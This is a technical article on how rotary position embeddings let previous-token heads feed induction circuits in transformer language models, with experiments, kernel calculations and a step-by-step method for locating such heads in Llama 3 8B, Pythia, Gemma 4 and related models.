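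The damage is to a previous-token head and not to an induction head, as expected if only the previous-token step relies on rotation. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) supports this with a different measure, which is how much rotation changes a head's query-key matrix relative to the matrix's size before rotation, averaged over offsets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In four RoPE models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads that did more induction had lower values, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74. An induction head has to find a match at any distance, so a large effect of rotation would interfere with its matching. Bento did not measure previous-token heads, so this is evidence only about the induction half of the circuit.

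### Why most previous-token heads barely matter

Between 92 and 99 percent of the heads in each model changed the induction loss by less than 0.01. These include other heads that give the previous token more than half their attention. A few heads with little previous-token attention had small effects, up to 0.17.

Li suggests redundancy: several heads supply the same information, so the model can do without one. But redundancy alone would also protect the model against the loss of L5H2 or L14H26. The induction heads may read from one previous-token head much more than from the others. Li checked this in Pythia 410M by measuring how strongly the weights of three induction heads overlap with what each earlier head writes. L5H2 ranked first for all three, out of 128, 160 and 176 earlier heads.

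Li's explanation for Llama is that the head with the most previous-token attention is in the first layer, "too early to feed induction". That reason is doubtful, because every later layer can use a first-layer head's output, and in a two-layer model the previous-token head has to be in the first layer. A better explanation may be that Llama's induction heads get most of their information from L14H26, but Li reports the overlap test only for Pythia and GPT-2.

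*Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) found a similar concentration in small RoPE models trained on a positional task. In a six-layer model, removing one first-layer head made accuracy collapse, while removing any other head made little difference. The same pattern appeared in a deeper model. One head may have been enough for that task, though, and a language model uses the previous token in many more ways.

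Separating redundancy from disuse requires removing several heads together. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads at once. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was correct on synthetic induction sequences.

| Model | Unchanged | Previous-token heads removed | Matched random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
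| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Removing the heads cut accuracy to almost zero in all three models, but accuracy was at most 4.8 percent beforehand. In OLMoE, removing random heads caused most of the same drop. Only the Pythia result clearly shows that the selected heads matter as a group, and the experiment does not show whether one of the eight was responsible. Because it removed whole heads, it also does not isolate the effect of their rotation.

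### When the phase appears during training

If a previous-token head needed the phase, it might acquire the phase before it began to attend to the previous token. Li looked for this in Pythia 160M and 410M by tracing each model's final previous-token head back through 22 checkpoints, from step 143,000 to the untrained model.

At the start of training, the head gave the previous token about 1 percent of its attention. By step 512, after about one billion training tokens, it gave 37 percent, and by step 1,000, 95 percent. The figures were the same in both models. Induction followed within the same period, as did the overlap between this head's output and the induction heads' weights.

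The weight signature, the share of a head's rotary interaction that lies in the sine components, appeared together with the previous-token behaviour. At step 512, before the behaviour formed, the head that would develop it ranked at the 3rd or 4th percentile in its model by this share. At step 1,000, it ranked between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Li had asked in advance whether the signature could predict which head would develop the behaviour, and it could not.

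Percentiles exaggerate the change, because all the heads have similar shares early in training. The previous-token head's share rose only from 0.500 at the start of training to 0.578 at the end. The low rank at step 512 is still interesting, because a head that scores offsets 0 and 1 equally can give each up to half the weight, and so can reach 37 percent without a strong preference for one direction. To reach 95 percent, it must also give the current token little weight, and the sine component is most useful for this. No public checkpoint exists between steps 512 and 1,000, so we can't tell whether the sine component grew slightly before the attention did.

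Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found similar timing with a different method. Wang used only the weights to score how well each component's output aligns with what each later component reads. In Pythia, the most strongly coupled pairs of heads appeared within the first thousand steps, while pairs with unusually weak alignment developed later. Li also found that over the 300 billion tokens after the circuit formed, most heads lost much of the rotational structure in their query-key matrices, while the previous-token heads kept theirs. Previous-token heads therefore stand out in a finished model partly because the other heads changed.

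### Training without the sine component

Li trained two-layer models with four heads per layer and no multi-layer perceptrons, because checkpoints cannot show what a model would have learned under different conditions. Each training sequence had a new random rule for which token follows which, and the next token matched the rule 90 percent of the time. The models therefore could not memorise the rule and had to learn induction.

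Li then added penalties to the training loss. One suppressed the sine component in every pair. Another forced the plain dot product of query and key to stay the same when two tokens swap roles. This second penalty restricts only the cosine coefficients, so a RoPE model can still use the phase freely. The table shows the time until the circuit formed, averaged over five runs per setting. The times for the two constrained RoPE settings are calculated from the reported ratios.

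| Position encoding | Constraint | Steps until the circuit formed | Ratio to no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned position vectors | None | 600 | 1 |
| Learned position vectors | Symmetric dot product | 1,740 | 2.9 |
| RoPE | None | 940 | 1 |
| RoPE | Symmetric dot product | about 1,560 | 1.66 |
| RoPE | Sine component suppressed | about 1,300 | 1.4 |

Every model eventually learned the task, including those without a sine component. The sine components made up only 0.5 percent of the rotary interaction in their previous-token heads, and the heads' kernels still peaked at offset 1. Li had predicted a larger effect. The claim that previous-token heads need the rotary phase is false, at least for this small model.

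Li interprets the 1.4-fold delay as evidence of a preference for the phase, since training takes longer to find a solution without it. That may be right, but the symmetric constraint delayed RoPE models even more, although their heads kept the phase and had kernels indistinguishable from those of unconstrained models. Some of the 1.4-fold delay could therefore arise because any penalty on the query and key matrices slows training. A similarly strong penalty on something irrelevant to position would be a useful control.

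### How a head can work with cosines alone

With b set to zero, the kernel is

K(r) = Σ_k a_k cos(rθ_k),

and the causal mask hides the mirror image of its peak, at offset −1. The difficult part is keeping the score low at offset 0, which lies between the two peaks.

One might try keeping the cosine half of the previous-token construction, with a_k = A_k cos θ_k. By the identity 2 cos θ cos *r*θ = cos((*r* − 1)θ) + cos((*r* + 1)θ), this gives

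K(r) = ½ Σ_k A_k cos((r − 1)θ_k) + ½ Σ_k A_k cos((r + 1)θ_k).

The kernel is now the average of the original peak at offset 1 and its mirror image at −1. RoPE's speeds stop at 1 radian per token, so each peak is more than one token wide and the two merge into one at offset 0. If the speeds were spread evenly from 0 to π radians per token, each peak would be one token wide and the two would stay separate.

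No other set of positive coefficients avoids this problem, because

K(0) − K(1) = Σ_k a_k (1 − cos θ_k),

and 1 − cos θ_k is positive at every RoPE speed. For the previous token to beat the current one, some of the a_k must be negative. In those pairs, the query's and key's parts point in opposite directions before rotation, which is the phase of 180 degrees that Li's penalty still allows.

The two fastest pairs are enough to show how this works. In a head with 32 coordinates, the size Li used, and a base of 10,000, they turn at 1 and 0.56 radians per token. The table compares three heads that use these pairs at strengths of 10 and 25.

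| Head | Offset −1 (masked) | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token construction | 6.63 | 26.55 | 35.00 | 26.55 | 6.63 |
| Same head, sine component deleted | 20.81 | 26.55 | 20.81 | 6.88 | −7.80 |
| Cosines only, coefficients −10 and +25 | 15.75 | 15.00 | 15.75 | 14.95 | 7.00 |

In the last head, the fast pair is negative and lowers the score of the current token most. The slower pair is positive and lowers the scores of tokens two or more places back. Together they leave a small peak at offset 1.

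The same calculation explains how a trained head can depend on the phase even though another model can do without it. If a head trained with the phase resembles the construction, its cosine coefficients are mostly positive, so deleting its sine component shifts its attention towards the current token. A model trained without the sine component can instead learn negative cosine coefficients.

With the cosine solution, however, the previous token scores only 0.75 more than its nearest rival, compared with 8.45 more in the construction. Matching the construction's lead would take about eleven times the strength, or queries and keys each about 3.4 times as long. With only these two pairs, a token ten places back would score 28, more than the previous token, so a working head needs more pairs to lower the scores of distant tokens. These requirements could be one reason the circuit took longer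 to form, although Li did not test this.

A head could also use content to reject the current token. The current token's query and key come from the same residual vector, so a head can learn to give a low score to any key that resembles its query. If its kernel also favours nearby tokens, the previous token would then get the highest score. The heads Li trained may have used negative coefficients, content or both.

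### Solutions without any rotation

A model with enough layers can also find the previous token without rotation. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) constructs a three-layer transformer with no position encoding that performs induction. The first layer computes each token's absolute position from the causal mask and the BOS token, and writes it to the residual stream. A head in the second layer uses these positions to attend only to the previous token, and the third layer contains the induction head. This construction shows that such weights exist, but not that training would produce them.

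Gelberg and colleagues' DroPE models recovered after losing all their rotation. These models are closer to practice, but they had first learned with rotation. Gelberg and colleagues also found that gradients towards previous-token patterns were weaker without rotation, which supports the idea of preference more directly than Li's delays do.

A solution that doesn't use the rotary phase may also fail on longer texts. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) describes models in which only some coordinates rotate, all of them fairly fast. Reducing the number of fast coordinates improved performance up to a point, but with further reductions, performance at longer contexts collapsed. The paper's hypothesis is that a model with too few fast coordinates learns to infer position from gradual drift in its internal vectors, a method that does not work on longer texts. Li's small models learned the task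 without the phase, but that result does not show how well their solution would work on texts much longer than those in training.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that promote them, gives another reason to be careful about extending results from small models to large ones. In its comparison of induction scores, the heads in Pythia 14M mostly changed in the same direction, while in Pythia 160M some became much weaker and others became stronger. A larger model may therefore have more ways to compensate for a constraint than Li's eight-head models. Nobody seems to have trained a full-sized language model with the sine component suppressed.

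### The missing test of the fast pairs

Li's intervention removes the sine component at every speed, so it does not isolate the fast pairs. It does act mainly through the fast pairs between offsets 0 and 1. If all 64 pairs of a Llama 3 8B head followed the construction at equal strength, the ten fastest would supply 98 percent of the sine component's contribution to the gap between the previous token and the current one. Slower pairs matter more further back. A pair turning at 0.01 radians per token barely distinguishes neighbours, but 100 tokens back its sine term is at 84 percent of its maximum. Deleting that term can change which distant tokens compete with the previous one, and the induction loss also includes this effect.

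No published experiment appears to change only the fast pairs of a previous-token head and then measure induction. Cheng and colleagues changed fast pairs but measured attention, not induction. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* zeroed fast pairs only in heads that search by content, not in previous-token heads.

Shi and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They took a trained model with 380 million parameters and 32 rotary pairs per head, and stopped two neighbouring pairs from rotating in every head at once. The average score on six tasks that involve finding answers in a text fell from 27.7 to 25.4 percent when they stopped the second and third fastest pairs, which turn at 0.75 and 0.56 radians per token. It fell to 21.6 percent when they instead stopped two pairs near 0.002 radians per token.

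The fastest pair kept rotating throughout, so this result is only weak evidence that fast pairs matter less than slow ones. If all 32 pairs had equal strength, stopping the second and third would remove only 39 percent of the previous token's lead over its neighbours, and a sharp head could still pick out the previous token. The tasks also need much more than induction, and some used texts that filled the model's whole context, where slow pairs are especially useful.

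Pythia 410M would be convenient for the missing test because its heads have only eight rotating pairs, and the fourth fastest turns at just 0.03 radians per token. Deleting the sine component of L5H2 in the three fastest pairs, and separately in the other five, would show how much of the rise in loss from 0.52 to 2.24 comes from fast rotation.

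## Finding previous-token computation in a Llama-class model

A search for previous-token heads in Llama 3 8B can start by running text through the model and measuring how much attention each head gives to offset 1. This requires no knowledge of rotary frequencies. The frequencies help to determine whether a head finds the previous token through its own rotation, and which rotary pairs to change to test that. They also explain why some methods developed on GPT-2 don't work on Llama.

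### What changes from GPT-2

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector **p** to each token's embedding **e**, so a first-layer head receives the sum of the two. If we ignore normalisation, its logit is

(**e**_i + **p**_i)ᵀ M (**e**_j + **p**_j), with M = W_qᵀW_k,

where W_q and W_k are the head's query and key matrices. One of the four terms, **p**_iᵀM**p**_j, depends only on the two positions. A researcher can compute it for every pair of positions without running any text, and a head that matches each position with the one before it will have its largest values just below the main diagonal.

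In later layers the positional information is harder to follow, but it stays in the residual stream. Averaging GPT-2 small's position vectors in groups of ten hardly changes the pattern of its clearest previous-token head, 4.11 (layer 4, head 11). This head relies on positional information that earlier heads have written, and its pattern breaks at tokens that cannot attend to their predecessor in the first four layers. Several of the earlier heads find the previous token less precisely, by favouring recent tokens and giving a low score to any key that resembles the query, which rules out the current token.

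RoPE models have no position vectors to look up. In the formula that Barbero and colleagues use, position enters only as a rotation between the query and key matrices:

logit(r) = **x**_iᵀ W_qᵀ R_r W_k **x**_j,

where **x** is a token's residual vector and R_r is the rotation for offset *r*. The matrix M on its own gives the correct logit only at offset 0. Heads can still write position-dependent results into the residual stream, but no table lists the vectors they use.

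A researcher can lower the position number of every query by one in a single head and leave every other head alone. A key *r* tokens back then gets the score that the head normally gives at offset *r* − 1. If the head finds the previous token through its own rotation, it should now attend two tokens back. If it matches information from earlier layers in its slow pairs, its attention should hardly change. The current token gets the score for offset −1, which the causal mask normally hides, so a head with a symmetric kernel would also attend to the current token.

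### What the weights alone reveal

Li looked for a signature of previous-token heads in M. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, while a matrix that turns vectors has complex ones. Li measures how rotational M is by

D = Σ |Im λ| / Σ |λ|,

where the sums run over its eigenvalues λ. D is 0 for a symmetric matrix. The table shows where the five strongest previous-token heads in each of seven models rank by D among all the heads in their model.

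| Model | How position enters | Median percentile of the top five heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned position vectors | 21 |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned position vectors | 23 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned position vectors | 14 |
| BLOOM 1.1B | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia 410M | RoPE on a quarter of each head | 89 |
| Pythia 1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of each head | 85 |
| Llama 3 8B | RoPE | 79 |

ALiBi lowers each logit by an amount that grows with distance, and doesn't change the queries or keys. The three RoPE models all rank above the other four, whether Li uses the top one, three or ten heads. If the position method made no difference, the chance of the three RoPE models ranking highest would be 1 in 35, the lowest possible with seven models. Head size doesn't explain the result, because Pythia 410M, a RoPE model, has heads of size 64, as do GPT-2 and OPT. But the RoPE models come from only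 two families, and only one model uses ALiBi.

Li's explanation for GPT-2 is that its heads match adjacent position vectors, which is close to a symmetric operation. In BLOOM, according to Li, the distance penalty supplies the position, so M needs no positional structure. This explanation is incomplete because the penalty is smallest for the current token, which a previous-token head must still reject. Giving low scores to keys that resemble the query would do this, and is also a symmetric operation.

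The high D values in RoPE models are harder to explain than they look, because M leaves out the rotation. In the theoretical previous-token head, the query matrix maps a shared component **u** to ψ, and the key matrix maps it to Rψ, which is ψ rotated by one position. Then M = (ψᵀRψ) **uu**ᵀ, which is symmetric, so D is 0. If the key matrix is instead the query matrix rotated by one position, and the head uses all its rotary pairs equally, M's eigenvalues are proportional to e^{±iθ_k}, and D is only 0.08 with Llama 3 8B's rotation speeds.

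Llama's L14H26 has a D of 0.61, about the same as a random matrix, while the median head in the RoPE models has a D of 0.40 to 0.45. A high D therefore seems to mean that a head has not learned the symmetric matching that other heads have. This is only indirect evidence that the head uses rotation.

Li's statistics on the sine components give more direct evidence about frequency. Across all 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B, a head's previous-token attention correlates at +0.50 with the share of its rotary interaction that lies in sine components, and at +0.68 with how concentrated those components are in fast pairs. These correlations support the link between previous-token attention and fast rotation across the whole model, whereas most of the other evidence comes from a few selected heads.

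But a correlation over all heads can be misleading, because it mostly describes heads that hardly attend to the previous token. In OPT, with the overall asymmetry of M held fixed, D has a correlation of 0.35 with previous-token attention across all heads, yet the five strongest previous-token heads are only at the 23rd percentile of D. In the RoPE models, D also failed to rank the confirmed previous-token heads against one another.

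Li then tested whether the rotary statistics could account for the link between D and previous-token attention. Adding them as controls reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.14 in Pythia 410M, from 0.50 to 0.31 in Pythia 1.4B, and from 0.33 to almost zero in Llama, though a different estimator leaves 0.075 there. In Llama, nearly all of the reduction came from controlling for where the sine components lie in the frequency range, while in Pythia it came from controlling for their size.

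A placebo test weakens this result. Li shuffled the rotating coordinates in the Pythia models, which gave them the wrong partners and speeds but left M unchanged. If the effect depended on the true pairs and speeds, the controls should have stopped working, but they still reduced the correlation by 31 to 38 percent on average. The true pairing did better than most of 50 shuffles in Pythia 410M (p = 0.039) but not clearly better in Pythia 1.4B (p = 0.12). Much of the effect in Pythia therefore comes from which coordinates rotate, whatever their speed. That cannot explain the Llama result, because every coordinate in Llama rotates, but Li reports no shuffle test for Llama.

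Li suggests using these statistics to flag positional heads without running the model. In Llama 3 8B, this would produce a long list, because the typical top-five previous-token head is at the 79th percentile by D, with about 215 heads ranked above it. Measuring attention directly takes little computation and gives a much shorter list.

### A search through Llama 3 8B

The first step is to score all 1,024 heads by their average attention at offset 1. Random tokens work well for this because they remove grammar and common phrases, but scores on them don't reveal heads that attend to the previous token only under some condition. Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, for example, would score close to zero because few random tokens are apostrophes, so it is worth scoring the heads on ordinary text as well.

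The ranking of the top heads depends on the text. Cheng and colleagues found that L0H2 scores highest on long documents, but L1H20 and L14H26 both score higher than it on random tokens. Li tested the base model instead of the Instruct version, using repeated random sequences, and found that a first-layer head ranked first and L14H26 second, with a score of 0.65. A shortlist is therefore safer than a single head, and the 50 heads that score at least 0.1 on documents are a reasonable choice.

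Scores at neighbouring offsets show how sharply each candidate head singles out the previous token. Eleven of the 50 heads also pass the threshold at offset 0, the current token, including L0H2, L14H8 and three heads in the last layer. L0H2 and L14H8 also pass at offset 2. L14H26 passes at offset 2 but not at offset 0, so it separates the previous token from the current one better than L0H2 does.

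The second step is to find out which pairs produce the pattern. For each pair, average the head's queries and keys before rotation, leaving out the BOS token. Let A_k be the product of the two average lengths divided by √*d*, and φ_k the angle from the average query to the average key. Pair *k* then adds

A_k [cos(θ_k − φ_k) − cos(*s*θ_k − φ_k)]

to the previous token's lead over the token at offset *s*. Summing this over pairs at *s* = 0, *s* = 2 and some larger offsets shows which pairs reject the neighbours and which reject distant tokens. A slow pair with a huge norm adds almost nothing to the lead over the neighbours, as it should.

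The averages leave out whatever varies between tokens, such as part of L14H26's keys, so one should compare the predicted kernel with the head's actual logits before relying on it.

The angle is essential here. The table shows the contribution of the fastest pair at a strength of 10 in three heads with identical norms.

| Angle from query to key | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
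| 0 | 10 | 5.4 | −4.2 |
| 1 radian | 5.4 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 2 radians | −4.2 | 5.4 | 10 |

The first is a diagonal head, the second a previous-token head, and the third attends two tokens back. They look alike in a plot of norms, which is why the diagonal and previous-token heads in Gemma 7B's first layer stand out in the same way. In Llama 3 8B, 100 heads pass the threshold at offset 0 or 1, but only half pass it at offset 1. If we used a perfect detector of heads that attend to the current or previous token to list previous-token heads, half the list would be wrong.

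Heads with mixed behaviour are easy to miss. If a slow rotary pair that directs attention to BOS dominates a head's norm, the head looks unremarkable in a plot of norms and has a low average score at offset 1, even though it computes which token came before. The best way to detect such a head is to look at its attention on individual tokens.

The third step is to change the head and measure the effect on the model's behavior. Stopping six fast pairs from rotating destroys most of the pattern in both L0H2 and L14H26, which confirms the mechanism in both heads but doesn't show which one matters for induction. Li found that deleting the sine components had by far the largest effect on induction in L14H26 and almost none in the first-layer head with the highest previous-token score.

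If L0H2 is Li's first-layer head, its blurred pattern might be part of the reason. An induction head has to distinguish a token that follows "Marta" from "Marta" itself, but L0H2 writes a mixture of the current token and the two before it. L0H2 may still be useful for other things, such as joining the fragments of a long word, which an induction test would not detect.

A researcher can also check whether the induction heads read from the chosen head. Li's overlap test, which compares what an earlier head writes with an induction head's M, identified L5H2 in Pythia 410M. In GPT-2, it ranked head 4.11 first among 60, 60 and 72 earlier heads for the three induction heads tested. The test is less exact in Llama because M describes a RoPE head only at offset 0. It should still be a fair approximation for induction heads, which rotation seems to affect less than other heads.

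Li leaves a more direct test, path patching, to future work. In Llama, this test would replace L14H26's output with the head's output on a different text, but only where later heads use that output to compute their keys. If induction then failed, that would show the induction heads depend on what L14H26 writes. Deleting the sine component doesn't show this, because it changes the head's output for every later part of the model.

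### Coordinates, shared keys and normalisation

Several details of a model's code can cause errors in the second step, and the layout of the pairs is the easiest to get wrong. Meta's original Llama weights use the neighbouring layout, while Hugging Face's version uses the split layout. Hugging Face's conversion script reorders the query and key matrices so that the first members of all the pairs come before all the second members, as shown in an excerpt in the forum thread *Why llama weight in huggingface need to do permute on wq/wk*. MaxText, Google's library for training language models, has code for Llama 3 that converts the split layout back to the neighbouring one.

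A model that runs with the wrong layout fails visibly. llama.cpp's *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path* fixes a bug where conversion to one compressed format skipped the reordering and the model produced gibberish. The same mistake in an analysis script is harder to notice. If the script pairs neighbouring coordinates in the Hugging Face version of Llama 3 8B, it splits the fastest pair's squared length equally, on average, between the first and 33rd apparent pairs. A head that uses only the fastest pair would then seem to also use a slow pair that turns at 0.0014 radians per token.

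This error would not show up in the logit at offset 0, where the dot product is the same however we group the coordinates, so the check has to use other offsets. Li rebuilt the logits from the separate pairs and their speeds, and they matched the models' own logits to about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one part in a hundred in 16-bit.

Shared keys also cause confusion. In Llama 3 8B, heads 0 to 3 of a layer share one set of keys, heads 4 to 7 share the next, and so on, so Cheng and colleagues' statistics for the keys of L0H0 and L0H2 are identical. The 50 heads on the shortlist use only 35 of the model's 256 sets of keys, compared with about 46 if they were scattered at random. The shortlist includes all four heads of the first group in layer 0.

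L14H26 is the only head in its group on the list. Editing its key matrix would also change L14H24, L14H25 and L14H27, which share it. Changing the queries or attention logits is better because each head has its own. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the layers of Gemma 4 31B that attend to the whole text have only four sets of keys.

Those layers also reuse the keys as values in all but the two smallest models, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Editing the key matrix there therefore changes both where a head attends and what it copies.

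Gemma 4 also normalises its queries and keys, and the code for Llama 4 has a setting for this. Normalisation divides each vector by its own length, so the logit is no longer a simple product of two residual vectors with M between them. Dividing a query by its length scales all of that query's logits equally, which changes how sharp the attention is but not which key gets the highest logit. Dividing the keys by their lengths can change which key that is. This should help a previous-token head, because a neighbour's key can no longer get the highest logit just by being longer overall, although its part in the fast pairs can still be longer.

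Normalisation also limits what we can learn from norms. In a head of size 256 with the usual division by 16, two normalised vectors can produce a logit of at most 16. The corresponding bound in Gemma 7B's first diagonal head reached 484. Most models then multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, which raises or lowers the limit, so any calculation of pair strengths must include it. If the scales differ within a pair, the result also depends on whether the model applies them before or after the rotation.

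In Qwen2.5, a search based on M would miss the large query and key biases, **b**_q and **b**_k. The term **b**_qᵀR_r**b**_k is the same for every text, so one can calculate part of a head's positional kernel from its weights, without averaging.

Llama 3.1's rescaling does not change the 29 fastest of the 64 pairs, so the ordinary formula still gives the right kernel near offset 1. It gives the wrong answer for how a head suppresses tokens thousands of places back, because the slower pairs have been rescaled. NVIDIA's documentation for its training software lists a separate function for the rescaled speeds, with a smooth blend between the pairs that keep their speed and those that slow down.

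### Models that rotate only some pairs or layers

Pythia and Gemma 4 both rotate a quarter of the coordinate pairs in a head, though Gemma 4 does so only in its global layers (those that attend to the whole text), and the two models use different sets of speeds. Pythia spreads the full range of speeds over the rotating pairs. Gemma 4 uses p-RoPE, which keeps the fastest quarter of the usual speeds and leaves the other pairs unrotated. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the formula for Gemma 4 and confirms that it pairs coordinates across the two halves of the head. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) specifies that coordinate *i* is paired with coordinate *i* + 256, so these heads have 512 coordinates.

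The table shows the resulting speeds in radians per token.

| Model | Pairs per head | Rotating pairs | Second-fastest speed | Slowest rotating speed | Pairs faster than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 32 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.00032 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 64 | 0.81 | 0.0000025 | 4 |
| Gemma 4, global layers | 256 | 64 | 0.95 | 0.033 | 13 |

For Pythia 410M, using the wrong rule, with the full head size of 64, would give the second pair a speed of 0.75 radians per token instead of 0.32. The rotating coordinates are the first 16 of each head in Pythia 410M, but the first 64 of each half of the head in Gemma 4's global layers.

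Gemma 4's global layers have plenty of fast pairs for previous-token heads. Every rotating pair in these layers completes a turn within about 190 tokens, so no single pair can rank distances beyond about 95 tokens. The unrotated pairs cannot track position by themselves, which makes these layers a cleaner place to study content matching than any layer of Llama 3. But most of Gemma 4's layers are local, which means they attend only to a window of recent tokens. Google DeepMind gives a ratio of five local layers to each global one, or four to one in the smallest model. The local layers rotate every pair, with a base of 10,000, and their window includes the previous token. A search for previous-token heads has to cover both kinds of layer and use the right base for each.

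Models that handle images may use more than one number for position. Qwen3-VL divides its 64 pairs into 24 for time, 20 for height and 20 for width, according to documentation from AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for its AI chips. The three kinds alternate from the fastest pair down. In plain text, the three position numbers advance together, and the model behaves like one with ordinary RoPE. Between neighbouring patches in a row of an image, only the width position changes, so two thirds of the fastest pairs don't turn. A head that reliably finds the previous token in text may therefore do something different on images, so a search for previous-token heads should use text alone.

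Other models leave whole layers unrotated. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), which collects Meta's public descriptions of its models, reports that Llama 4 Scout alternates layers that use RoPE with layers that have no position embedding. Llama Stack's *fix*, a change to software for running Llama models, includes a setting for how often unrotated layers occur. Raschka lists SmolLM3, Tiny Aya, Arcee Trinity and Sarvam 105B as also omitting RoPE in some layers.

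On long texts, Scout also adjusts the sharpness of attention by multiplying all of a query's logits by the same number. This doesn't move a head's peak, but it can change how many heads pass a fixed threshold. The Llama 4 settings include a chunk size for attention. In a layer that attends only within chunks, the first token of each chunk cannot attend to the token before it, so even a perfect previous-token head fails there.

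A layer without rotary embeddings has no rotary frequencies to analyze, and lowering a query's position number by one has no effect on it. When two tokens enter such a layer with identical vectors, a head there cannot form the previous-token pattern on its own. If the first step of the search finds a strong previous-token head in this kind of layer, earlier layers must have written the positional information into the residual stream. The head can then be studied in the same way as GPT-2's head 4.11, by blocking attention to the previous token in the earlier layers and checking whether the pattern breaks.
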